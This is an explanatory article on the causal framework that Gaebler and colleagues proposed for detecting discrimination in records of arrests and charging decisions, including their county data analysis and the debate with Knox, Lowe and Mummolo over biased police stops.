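# The Gaebler et al. causal framework for observational studies of discrimination, and Julian Nyarko's related work

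## The problem of finding discrimination in records of decisions

Observational studies of discrimination use records of real decisions, such as loan approvals, hires or criminal charges, to find out whether decision-makers treated people differently because of race or gender. Researchers run no experiment and can use only what the bank, employer or court recorded. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions under which such records can show that a decision-maker discriminated.

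Their main example comes from criminal justice. Police officers arrest people and write a report on each incident. Prosecutors in the district attorney's office read the report and decide whether to press charges. A researcher who wants to know whether those prosecutors treat Black and white suspects differently may be able to get the reports and the charging decisions, but only for people whom the police arrested. There may be no record of the people whom officers considered arresting but let go. The officers' choices may also have depended on race in ways that nobody can reconstruct from the reports, so the researcher has to judge the prosecutors using a set of cases that may already reflect bias by the police.

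### Benchmark analysis and potential outcomes

Researchers usually look for discrimination with benchmark analysis, which compares decision rates between groups after adjusting for relevant factors. For example, they might compare how often prosecutors charge Black and white suspects whose cases are otherwise alike. They usually make the adjustment with a regression, an equation that predicts each decision from the recorded factors and the person's race. The estimated gap is the difference still associated with race after accounting for the other factors in the equation. Gaebler and colleagues cite studies of this type in banking, employment, education, healthcare, housing and criminal justice.

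Researchers often describe the remaining gap as an effect of race. This is a causal claim about what would have happened to the same people had their race been different, and the records don't contain that information.

Suppose a prosecutor is deciding whether to charge an arrested man. Y(w) is the decision the prosecutor would make if they believed the man was white, and Y(b) is the decision they would make if they believed he was Black, where 1 means a charge and 0 means no charge. The effect of perceived race in his case is Y(b) − Y(w). It is 1 if the prosecutor would charge him only if they believed he was Black, −1 if they would charge him only if they believed he was white, and 0 if they would make the same decision either way. Statisticians call Y(w) and Y(b) potential outcomes and treat both as facts about the case, whether or not anyone observes them.

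The records contain only one of the two decisions for each suspect. If the prosecutor takes the man to be Black and charges him, Y(b) is known but Y(w) is not, and further information about what happened to him cannot reveal it. A researcher can hope to estimate the average of Y(b) − Y(w) over many people by using decisions about white suspects in place of the missing decisions for Black suspects, and vice versa. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable in an experiment, but with records of real decisions the researcher has to argue that the adjustment has made them comparable. Gaebler and colleagues name three ways that argument can fail: the researcher may have left out factors that matter, discrimination may already have shaped the data, and it may be unclear what changing someone's race would mean.

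### Missing factors and filtered samples

Omitted-variable bias is the error caused by leaving out a factor that affects the decision and differs between the groups. In an example from Gaebler and colleagues, prosecutors read witness statements that are missing from the analyst's files, and such statements are more common in white suspects' cases.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly this could mislead an analyst. Suppose prosecutors charge 80 percent of suspects when there is a witness statement and 40 percent when there is none, regardless of race. Statements exist for 70 out of 100 white suspects and 40 out of 100 Black suspects, so the prosecutors charge 68 of the white suspects and 56 of the Black suspects. An analyst who cannot see the statements finds that white suspects are charged at a rate 12 points higher, although nobody has discriminated. Now suppose the prosecutors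 do discriminate, and charge Black suspects at rates 12 points higher than white suspects, or 92 percent with a statement and 52 percent without. They then charge 68 out of 100 suspects in each group, and the analyst finds no gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) point out in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that employers see far more about an applicant than labor force surveys record, so two workers who look alike to the researcher may look quite different to the employer.

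Adjusting for more factors, the obvious remedy, can introduce post-treatment bias, which is the error that comes from adjusting for, or selecting on, something that the treatment affected. (Statisticians use "treatment" for the factor whose effect they are studying, here race.) Suppose that officers arrest Black people merely for standing near a drug sale, but arrest white people only on seeing drugs change hands. The white suspects who reach the prosecutor will then have stronger evidence against them on average, and a prosecutor who goes by the evidence alone will charge them more often. If the researcher looks only at arrested people, the officers' discrimination distorts the comparison. Adjusting for criminal records can cause a similar problem. If police discrimination produced some of the earlier convictions, and the researcher wants to measure the whole effect of race on how people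 fare, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

This worry has been greatest in research on policing. Many of these studies rely on officers' records of the stops they made, which leave out everyone the officers chose not to stop.

### From race to perceived race

A more basic difficulty would remain even with perfect data. Statisticians say there is "no causation without manipulation", a phrase Gaebler and colleagues trace to a 1986 paper by Paul Holland. A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, so it is clear what the drug's effect means, but nobody can assign a race to someone. It is also hard to say whether the same man, with a different race, would have the same parents, schooling or address.

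Greiner's 2007 talk *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* added a second reason for doubt. If a person's race is the treatment, it begins at birth, and virtually everything a researcher could measure comes after it. Education, income and criminal record would all be post-treatment, so adjusting for any of them would be suspect.

His answer was to study perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself, an approach that Greiner and Rubin (2011) worked out in full in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. Perceived race is the race that a decision-maker takes a person to be. Unlike race, an experimenter could change it, and it starts at a definite moment, when the decision-maker first forms the impression. Gaebler and colleagues adopt this idea. In their charging example, the imagined experiment replaces "white" with "Black" in the incident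 report, or the reverse, and leaves everything else in the report unchanged. The effect of perceived race is the resulting difference in charging rates.

Economists have run this kind of experiment on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half the résumés a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other half a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. Because the experiment works only if the names change what employers believe about an applicant's race, they then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the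 birth records but which many people do not associate with being Black.

Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight additional years of experience. Because names were assigned to résumés at random, differences in the rest of the résumé can't explain the gap. But a name might suggest more than race to employers, such as social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by looking up how educated the mothers of children with each name tended to be, and found little relation between that and callbacks.

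In a later and much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 individual companies as discriminating against them.

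A theory of records is needed mainly because such experiments aren't always possible. Researchers have tried similar experiments with prosecutors. Gaebler and colleagues mention one study that gave prosecutors hypothetical cases with the suspect's race varied at random, and a field trial that masked race in the police narratives prosecutors used to make real charging decisions. But nobody can randomize decisions that an office has already made, and courts and legislatures will often want to know about those decisions.

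Studying perceived race lets researchers answer only some causal questions about race. In *Causation and Manipulation, V*, a blog post written while he was developing the idea, Greiner (2006) argued that the approach works only when the researcher can identify a specific actor, such as a jury in a death penalty case or a firm defending itself against a discrimination suit. "The public" and all employers in the United States taken together do not qualify, because there is no single moment at which such an actor perceives anyone. On this view, the approach cannot determine the effect of gender on salaries nationwide or of a candidate's race on an election.

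Choosing the moment also means judging what the decision-maker is responsible for. In *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 post, Greiner observed that starting the clock when the decision-maker first perceives a person's race excuses the decision-maker for everything that happened earlier. Employers are usually not legally responsible for discrimination in the schools their applicants attended, so a study of hiring can take applicants' education as given. Greiner contrasts this with a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest in them. If earlier stereotyping shaped that interest, and the university is legally required to address it, a researcher cannot adjust for interest and treat the remaining difference in spending as the effect of sex.

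In the charging example, two people perceive the suspect's race at different times. The officer perceives it in the street before the arrest, and the prosecutor perceives it after the arrest, when reading the file. The arrest is therefore post-treatment for a study of the officer but not for a study of the prosecutor. Gaebler and colleagues base their framework on this difference in timing.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

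American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a policy has an unjustified unequal effect, regardless of intent. An effect of perceived race bears directly only on disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits both kinds, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), but discrimination claims under the Constitution require intentional discrimination.

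The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer that hires only people at least six feet tall to work in its stockroom. The rule excludes far more women than men, so the employer would have to show a legitimate need for it, such as reaching the shelves, and could still lose if step stools would work as well. If the employer applies the rule equally to everyone, changing an applicant's perceived sex but not their height would not change the decision. The test of perceived traits would therefore show zero effect of perceived sex, even though the rule may be unlawful.

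This is why Gaebler and colleagues tie their measure to disparate treatment, which they describe as action motivated by animus or other discriminatory intent. The measure fits the wording of the law fairly closely, since Greiner noted that the statutes typically forbid action taken "because of" or "on account of" a trait. A study that finds no effect of perceived race does not rule out disparate impact.

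An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability in all contexts. According to the U.S. Department of Education (2026), the Justice Department removed this liability in December 2025 from its rules under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not stop private plaintiffs from bringing disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

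### The paper's origins and Julian Nyarko's connection to it

The framework has six authors: Johann Gaebler, William Cai and Guillaume Basse, all then at Stanford; Ravi Shroff and Jennifer Hill of New York University; and Sharad Goel of the Harvard Kennedy School. They released it as a preprint in 2020 with a more combative title, "Deconstructing Claims of Post-Treatment Bias in Observational Studies of Discrimination". It began as a reply to Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo, who had argued earlier that year that studies of police records are biased when the records cover only people whom officers chose to stop. *Statistics and Public Policy* received the manuscript in October 2020, accepted it in December 2021 and published it in 2022. By then the authors had given it its current title and recast it as a general framework, though they still answered Knox, Lowe and Mummolo at length.

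Julian Nyarko is not one of the framework paper's six authors, but they thank him in the acknowledgements, and he has written related work with Goel. Stanford Law School's *Julian Nyarko* page lists him as Professor of Law, co-chair of the Stanford Law AI Initiative and senior fellow at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He uses computational methods to study legal questions, especially contracts, and often writes about algorithmic fairness. According to Nyarko's *CV* (2025), he joined the Stanford faculty in 2019 after a doctorate at Berkeley and a fellowship at Columbia. His closest link to the framework is Grossman, Nyarko and Goel's *Racial Bias as a Multi-Stage, Multi-Actor Problem* (2023), an article on pretrial detention. It cites the framework and also examines how several officials make successive decisions about the same person.

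## The authors' method and what it found in charging decisions

The framework treats the arrest and the charge as two decisions, each with its own perception of race. Gaebler and colleagues describe every person whom an officer might arrest with five quantities, listed here in the order in which events fix them:

- D is the race the police officer perceives, either w (white) or b (Black).
- M is the arrest decision, 1 for an arrest and 0 for none.
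- X stands for the recorded factors other than race, such as criminal history and what the incident report describes.
- Z is the race the prosecutor perceives on reading the file.
- Y is the charging decision, 1 for a charge and 0 for none.

The prosecutor reads the file only after the arrest, so M and X come after D but before Z. The arrest and the contents of the incident report are therefore post-treatment in a study of the officer but not in a study of the prosecutor.

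In real records, D and Z almost always agree because the prosecutor usually learns the suspect's race from the officer's report. The model requires only that D and Z could differ, as they would if someone changed the stated race after the arrest but before the prosecutor read the file. The model can also apply to a single official who forms two impressions, such as an officer who stops a driver after glimpsing their skin tone, then revises their impression of the driver's race after reading the name on the license.

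The charging decision now depends on the race the prosecutor perceives, z, and whether the police made an arrest, m, so its potential outcomes become Y(z, m). Prosecutors cannot charge someone the police let go, so Y(b, 0) and Y(w, 0) are both 0. For someone who was arrested, Y(b, 1) and Y(w, 1) are the decisions a prosecutor would make on the same file if they perceived the person as Black or as white, respectively.

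### The second-stage effect

The quantity that Gaebler and colleagues want to estimate is the second-stage sample average treatment effect:

SATE_M = E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1]

E stands for an average, and the condition after the bar restricts it to people the police arrested. A value of 0.05 would mean that prosecutors would charge five more of every hundred arrested people if they perceived them all as Black than if they perceived them all as white.

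SATE_M is a narrow measure. If officers left exculpatory details out of their reports on Black suspects, and prosecutors responded to the reports in the same way whatever the suspect's race, Black suspects would face more charges as a result, but SATE_M would be zero because the prosecutors added nothing to the officers' bias. The total effect, which covers both the arrest and the charge, would include the officers' part. SATE_M is also an average, so it could be close to zero in an office where some prosecutors are harsher on Black suspects and others are harsher on white ones.

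### From the records to the effect

Two conditions allow a researcher to calculate SATE_M from the files of arrested people alone. Subset ignorability requires that

Y(z, 1) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = w and z = b

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among arrested people with the same recorded factors, those whom the prosecutor perceives as Black and those whom the prosecutor perceives as white must be alike, on average, in how the prosecutor would treat them under either perception. The condition does not require prosecutors to ignore race. They may discriminate heavily, as long as the two groups of files would have received the same treatment had the stated race been the same.

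Overlap requires that Pr(Z = z | X = x, M = 1) be greater than zero for both races and for every combination of factors x that occurs among arrested people. It would fail if the police arrested only Black people for some offense, because there would be no white suspects to compare them with. Researchers could drop that offense, but their results would then apply only to the remaining cases. They can check overlap in the data, but not subset ignorability, because it concerns decisions that prosecutors never made.

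The proof that these conditions are enough is short. Begin by splitting the arrested people into groups with identical recorded factors. SATE_M is the average of the effects within the groups, weighted by each group's share of all arrests. Within a group, subset ignorability means that the average of Y(b, 1) over everyone equals its average over just the people whom the prosecutor perceived as Black, and overlap ensures that there are some such people. For them, Y(b, 1) is the decision the prosecutor actually made, which is in the records. The same reasoning applies to Y(w, 1) and the people perceived as white. Substituting the recorded decisions gives

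SATE_M = Σ_x (E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1]) × Pr(X = x | M = 1)

where Σ_x means a sum over all the groups. Everything on the right-hand side is something a researcher can count. To estimate it, the researcher subtracts the white charging rate from the Black charging rate in each group and takes the weighted average of the gaps. Statisticians call this the stratified difference in means. It is benchmark analysis in its simplest form, so the theorem gives a causal meaning to something researchers were already doing and states what they must assume to claim it.

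A researcher needs data on the factors that shaped the prosecutor's decision, but not on the officer's reasons for making the arrest, because those reasons don't appear in the formula.

In a hypothetical example, the police arrest 500 Black and 500 white people. Apart from possibly race, prosecutors consider only whether the incident report describes a drug sale.

| Incident report | Black arrestees charged | White arrestees charged | Gap (points) | Share of arrests |
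|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a drug sale | 70 of 100 (70%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | +10 | 40% |
| Describes no drug sale | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | +10 | 60% |
| All reports together | 230 of 500 (46%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | −2 | 100% |

The adjusted gap is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10, or 10 points. Its standard error is about 3.3 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 points. A researcher without the reports would see only the bottom row and conclude that prosecutors were slightly harder on white suspects. The sign reverses because reports of a sale are three times as common among the white arrestees, and prosecutors charge those cases more often.

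The calculation doesn't depend on why the reports differ. The officers may have arrested many Black bystanders, or they may have written careless reports. The prosecutors had only the reports to go on, so a researcher who also has them can compare cases that looked similar to the prosecutors.

### The simulation

Gaebler and colleagues checked this reasoning on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true effect. In the simulation, 30 percent of the people police encounter are Black. Officers see 30 percent of the white people they encounter, and 20 percent of the Black people, taking part in a drug transaction. They are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person who behaves the same way, and more likely to report that a Black person was dealing. Prosecutors decide whether to charge based on the report, the suspect's criminal history and the suspect's race, without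 seeing the behavior itself.

The authors combined five levels of officer bias with five levels of prosecutor bias and generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each of the 25 combinations. When the analysis included both the criminal history and the police report, the estimates centered on the true effect in every combination, however biased the officers were. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained that effect 94 to 96 percent of the time.

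Without the report, the estimates were too low in every setting, and the intervals contained the true value only 1 to 30 percent of the time. As in the invented example, fewer of the Black arrestees had been dealing, so fewer of their reports described a sale, and their weaker cases made prosecutors look lenient toward them. The large samples narrowed the intervals without correcting this error.

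The simulation confirms that bias in the arrests does not by itself invalidate the estimate. It is less informative about real prosecutors' offices because the authors wrote the simulated prosecutors' decision rule themselves. They therefore knew exactly which factors a complete record had to contain, and their regression had the same form as the rule.

### Felony arrests in one county

The real data covered people arrested for felonies in a large, unnamed American county between 2013 and 2019. The race analysis used 25,918 cases, 14,686 with Black suspects and 11,232 with non-Hispanic white suspects. The county appears to have recorded both Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people as "white", so the authors inferred Hispanic ethnicity from surnames. The gender analysis used 34,871 cases, 29,283 of them involving men.

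For each case the authors had the alleged offenses, the suspect's criminal history, and the place, date and time of the incident. They also knew whether there was body-camera footage and whether the case involved a weapon, an elderly victim or a gang. With this many factors, hardly any two cases are identical, and sorting them into groups as in the table above would leave most groups nearly empty. The authors therefore used a linear regression:

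E[Y | Z, X] = β₀ + β₁Z + β₂X

Here Z is 1 for a Black suspect and 0 for a white one (or 1 for a man and 0 for a woman), and β₁ is the estimate of SATE_M. This adds the assumption that a weighted sum of the factors describes charging rates well enough.

To check overlap, the authors predicted each suspect's race and gender from the other factors. Cases with near-certain predictions would have lacked comparable cases with suspects of the other race or gender. The vast majority of predictions were far from certain, so the authors kept all the data.

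Prosecutors charged 51 percent of Black suspects and 50 percent of white suspects. After adjustment, the estimated effect of being perceived as Black was a decrease of 0.8 percentage points in the charging rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 1.8-point decrease to a 0.2-point increase. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Adjusting for the recorded factors reduced this gap to an estimated 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.7, so those factors account for more than half of the raw gap.

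Other studies of charging have had mixed results. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Rehavi and Starr, who followed nearly 40,000 people through the federal system and traced much of the racial gap in sentences to prosecutors' use of charges that carry mandatory minimum terms. In San Francisco, however, MacDonald and Raphael found that prosecutors charged white suspects slightly more often than similar Black suspects.

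### How much could a missing factor change?

The regression predicts charging decisions well. Given one charged and one uncharged case, it rates the charged case as more likely to be charged 86 percent of the time. But prosecutors also used information that the dataset lacks, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly. The authors therefore asked how strong a missing factor would have to be to change their results, using a method introduced in *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020). Few researchers do this kind of analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett found a formal sensitivity analysis in only four of the 64 articles published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly set out a non-experimental strategy for causal claims.

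Cinelli and Hazlett measure a missing factor's relationship to race, and its relationship to charging, with a partial R², which is the share of the remaining variation that the missing factor would explain once the regression has used everything on record. Call the share for race R²_Z and the share for charging R²_Y. The size of the bias is then

√(R²_Y × R²_Z / (1 − R²_Z)) × SE × √df

where SE is the standard error of the original estimate and df is roughly the number of cases. If either share is zero, so is the bias. Forensic evidence could matter enormously to prosecutors and still do no harm to the race estimate, provided it was equally strong in otherwise similar Black and white suspects' cases.

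Readers can do this calculation from published results, as Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for the method. Based on the interval and sample size for race, a factor explaining about 1 percent of the remaining variation in both race and charging could bring the estimate to zero. For gender the figure is about 2 percent. These thresholds are low, but for race that is mostly because the estimate was already so close to zero. Moving it from −0.8 points to +0.2 would change its sign but otherwise matter little. A more useful test is whether a missing factor could be hiding a substantial effect. By the same formula, it would have to explain about 7 percent of the remaining variation in both race and charging to move the race estimate to +5 points.

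To judge whether such a factor is plausible, the authors compared it with the recorded factors. A missing factor as strong as criminal history or the presence of a weapon could not change the sign of either estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offenses or the police district could change the sign for race and would come close to doing so for gender. In the most extreme comparison, a missing factor as strong as all the recorded factors combined, except the alleged offenses, could move the race estimate above 13 points.

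The authors conclude that perceived race and gender have "limited effects" on charging in this county. That conclusion is compatible with a possible effect of 13 points, because the figure is better understood as an outer limit than as a likely error. To produce an error that large, a single missing factor would have to be as strongly related to both race and charging as the district, the criminal history, the weapon and the other factors combined. It is hard to think of a piece of evidence that would be. Forensic results surely influence prosecutors, but they would have to differ greatly between Black and white suspects accused of the same offense in the same district with similar records.

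Smaller errors are harder to dismiss, and in an office that handles thousands of cases, a hidden effect of 5 points would matter to many people. The comparison with recorded factors may also understate the possible bias. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that leaving out a factor distorts the apparent strength of those that remain. Taking the remaining factors' partial R² values at face value can therefore understate the bias that an equally strong missing factor would cause, and they offer a corrected bound. Gaebler and colleagues seem to use the uncorrected comparison, since they describe fitting the regression with and without each set of factors and plotting the resulting values.

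"Limited effects" is therefore a reasonable judgment about this office, but it depends on assumptions about the missing evidence. The data alone show only that charging rates for Black and white suspects were almost equal after adjusting for what the county recorded.

### A test that needs no recorded factors

Two of the researchers, Gaebler and Goel, later developed a test that avoids the problem of missing factors by not adjusting for any. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (2025) combines unadjusted benchmark analysis with the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed. An outcome test compares how well decisions turn out across groups. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard by lending only to exceptionally safe ones.

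The outcome test can be wrong even when the standard is the same for everyone. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank lends to anybody with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. One group of borrowers repays 71 percent of the time and the other 64 percent, only because the first group contains more very safe applicants. The outcome test would wrongly suggest discrimination against the first group. Gaebler and Goel's combined test finds discrimination only when a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. Here it would be inconclusive, because the group that repays more often is also approved more often.

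The guarantee depends on an assumption about risk, which here means the chance of repayment as the lender could estimate it. As that chance rises, the share of applicants from a given group must move in only one direction. Under this assumption, if the bank applies one standard to both groups, the safer group will have both a higher approval rate and a higher repayment rate, so the two tests will disagree. Lowering the standard for a group can only raise its approval rate and reduce its repayment rate. So if a group has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than the other, the bank must be holding it to a higher standard.

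The assumption can fail when lenders find it much easier to tell good risks from bad ones in one group. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, constructed a case in which a bank applies the same standard to everyone but approves 38 percent of applicants in one group and 50 percent in the other. Among borrowers, 67 percent of the first group repay, compared with 62 percent of the second, so the combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination. But in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, they found that the assumption approximately held, and in simulations based on those data the test almost never indicated the wrong direction.

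They then applied it to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. The decision was whether to search the person, and a search succeeded if officers found contraband. Because being searched is a burden, the criteria reverse, and the test finds discrimination if officers search a group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. It found discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people in comparison with Black people.

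Gaebler and Goel could not check their assumption in the California data because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. They relied on evidence that it held approximately in other police data. Their test also targets a double standard rather than SATE_M. That double standard might come from animus or from honest misjudgment of one group's risk, and the test does not estimate its size. Gaebler and Goel applied the test only to what officers did after a stop, not to the stops themselves, partly because it is unclear whom to count among the people an officer could have stopped.

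## Whether biased stops and arrests spoil the estimate

A police officer who uses force on someone has usually decided moments earlier to stop that person, and police departments keep records only of the stops. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argued that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, these records will mislead anyone who uses them to measure discrimination in the use of force. They and Gaebler et al. debated for much of 2020 how broadly this problem applies.

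### Jaywalkers and assaults

Suppose officers stop white civilians only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop minority civilians for both serious crimes and jaywalking. Assaults lead to force more often than jaywalking does, so a simple comparison of force rates will make the police look gentler toward minorities than they are.

Knox and colleagues make this precise by sorting encounters according to what the officer would do with a civilian of either race:

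- In an always-stop encounter, the officer would stop the civilian whatever their race.
- In a minority-only encounter, the officer would stop a minority civilian but let a white civilian pass.
- In a white-only encounter, the officer would do the reverse. Knox and colleagues think these are rare or nonexistent.
- In a never-stop encounter, the officer would let anyone pass, so there is no record.

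Recorded stops of minority civilians include always-stop and minority-only encounters, while recorded stops of white civilians include always-stop and white-only encounters. Nobody can tell which group a stop belongs to, because that depends on what the officer would have done if the civilian had been of the other race.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Officers encounter 100 minority and 100 white civilians. In each group, half are committing assault and half are jaywalking. Officers use force in 50 percent of assault stops and 10 percent of jaywalking stops, regardless of race.

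| Encounter | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 50 stops, force in 25 | 50 stops, force in 25 |
| Jaywalking | 50 stops, force in 5 | no stops |
| All recorded stops | 100 stops, force in 30 (30%) | 50 stops, force in 25 (50%) |

The true second-stage effect is zero, since race makes no difference to what officers do after a stop. But in the records, the force rate is 20 points higher for white civilians. If officers did discriminate against minorities in using force, a gap like this could completely hide that discrimination.

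If records reliably separated assaults from jaywalking, a researcher could compare assaults with assaults and correctly find no difference. Knox and colleagues worry more about factors that reports seldom capture, such as how suspicious or threatened the officer felt. Suspicion can make an officer more likely both to stop someone and to use force, and officers have legal reasons to slant their written accounts of it.

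### The knife-edge charge

In August 2020 the critics answered the framework directly. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, asked what would have to be true for subset ignorability, the framework's main assumption, to hold in police records. They began with the most favorable case, in which race is as good as random when an encounter begins. Let A, B and C be the shares of always-stop, minority-only and white-only encounters, and let F be the rate at which officers would use force in each group after a stop. Subset ignorability then requires

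(A × F_A + B × F_B) / (A + B) = (A × F_A + C × F_C) / (A + C)

The left side averages over recorded minority stops, and the right side averages over recorded white stops. Both sides use force rates for civilians of the same race, and the equation has to hold for each race. If there are no white-only encounters, it reduces to F_A = F_B, so officers would have to use force against jaywalkers at the same rate as against people committing assault.

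With white-only encounters, the two sides can balance by coincidence. In one of the critics' hypothetical cases, the shares are 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 and the force rates are 100, 75 and 50 percent, so both sides come to 83 percent. If the last rate is 40 percent instead, the right side falls to 80. Knox and colleagues call this a "knife-edge" condition because almost any change in the numbers breaks it. Randomly assigning civilians to encounters would not guarantee the balance, since officers would still choose whom to stop. If the encounters also differ from the start in ways the records omit, the bias from selection has to cancel the omitted-variable bias exactly.

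The algebra is correct, but it does not settle the matter. Any assumption that a study has left out nothing important requires an exact equality, including the critics' own assumption that race is as good as random among encounters with the same recorded features. Such an assumption is credible if there is a reason to expect the equality to hold at least approximately, and it is hard to think of such a reason for an officer who stops people and then uses force on some of them.

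### One officer or two officials

Prosecutors were not present at the arrest, so an officer's unmeasured suspicion can affect the charge only through the case file. If the researcher has the whole file, suspects with similar files are comparable because of how prosecutors make charging decisions, and this doesn't require charging rates to coincide by chance.

The critics accept this logic. Knox and colleagues write that the ordinary comparison is unbiased if any one of three causal links is missing: from race to the stop, from the hidden factor to the stop, or from the hidden factor to the later decision. The September 2020 revision of *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* diagrams these cases and acknowledges that they may be useful for studying discrimination in other settings. It rejects them for police violence mainly because the same officer makes both the stop and the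 later decision.

Much of the dispute arose from early drafts of the framework, which the August reply addressed. According to Knox and colleagues, the first draft stated that its formal results "hold unaltered" whether there are two decision-makers or one. In the 2022 version, Gaebler and colleagues say only that it "may be possible" to apply the framework to a single decision-maker. They concede that officers' use of force is a hard case, because it is difficult to imagine changing the race an officer perceives once the encounter is under way.

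The critics also acknowledged that their wording had been imprecise. In the first draft, Gaebler and colleagues had accused them of a mathematical error for calling certain assumptions "necessary" when other assumptions would also do. In a 2020 blog post, *Is this estimand really an average treatment effect?*, the statistician Qingyuan Zhao called the criticism "valid but misplaced". Zhao agreed that subset ignorability is mathematically weaker than the assumptions Knox and colleagues had listed, but could hardly imagine a situation in policing where it would hold and those assumptions would not.

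Having an officer decide on the arrest and a prosecutor decide on the charge helps only to the extent that the researcher sees the information that passes between them. If the prosecutor telephones the officer, the officer's suspicion can influence the charge without appearing in the file. Separating the two decisions therefore turns selection into a problem of missing factors. A researcher can examine this problem with a sensitivity analysis, but the missing factors can still bias the estimate.

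### The total effect and the choice of starting point

Even a perfect estimate of the second-stage effect leaves out the harm done by the first decision. The total effect includes it:

TE = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

M(b) and M(w) are the first decisions a person would receive if the first decider perceived them as Black or as white. The formula describes a hypothetical change in perceived race that occurs before the first decision and lasts through the second. It averages over everyone who faces the first decision, including people who never reach the second.

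In the jaywalking example, the total effect is 5 percentage points against minorities. Perceived race makes no difference in the half of encounters that involve assault. In the other half, a minority civilian is stopped and has a 10 percent chance of facing force, while a white civilian faces neither. The second-stage effect is nevertheless zero, and the recorded rate of force is 20 points higher for white civilians.

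Gaebler and colleagues argue that whether an effect is a total effect or SATE_M, their second-stage effect, depends largely on where one says the process starts. For example, among people the police have stopped, the combined effect of race on arrest and charging is a total effect if the process starts with the arrest decision. If it starts one step earlier, with the decision to stop, then the stop is the first stage and the same quantity is a second-stage effect. They add that there is no natural starting point. An officer may be patrolling a neighborhood because of its racial composition, and even before a person is born, their parents' race has affected the family's life.

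This is right as a point about definitions, and it fairly answers anyone who thinks the total effect captures all discrimination. Knox and colleagues likewise set aside decisions made before an encounter, such as where to send patrols. But Gaebler and colleagues note in a footnote that estimating the combined effect of arrest and charging requires records of everyone the police stopped, and that using only the people arrested would generally bring back post-treatment bias. A researcher who has only arrest files can study the prosecutors' contribution but can't estimate the combined effect just by redefining the starting point.

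### Bounds on discriminatory force

Knox and colleagues mainly want to estimate a version of the total effect, limited to people whom officers actually stopped. They ask how much less force those people would have faced if they had been white from the beginning, including the force avoided because some of the stops would never have happened. They consider the second-stage effect a strange target in policing because estimating it means asking how an officer would treat a white jaywalker whom that officer would never have stopped.

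Their method relies on four assumptions. Officers report every encounter in which they use force. There are no white-only encounters. Force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in minority-only ones. And among encounters with the same recorded features, civilian race is as good as random. For minority stops, the effect is then

minority force rate − (1 − ρ) × white force rate

where ρ is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. Had those civilians been white, there would have been no stop and no force, so the white force rate applies only to the remaining share, 1 − ρ. In the jaywalking example ρ is one half, and the formula gives 30 − 0.5 × 50, or 5 points, which is correct. For stops of all races together, the method yields a range instead of a single number.

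Knox and colleagues could not estimate ρ from the records, so they took it from earlier research on New York. A study of police stops by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss implied that differences in prior arrest rates could not explain 32 percent of stops of Black civilians. Goel, Rao and Shroff found that police turned up evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8 percent of stops of white civilians and 2.5 percent of stops of Black civilians. Even if discriminatory stops never turned up such evidence, they would have to make up 34 percent of stops of Black civilians to lower the rate from 3.8 to 2.5 percent. Goel and Shroff later helped write the framework.

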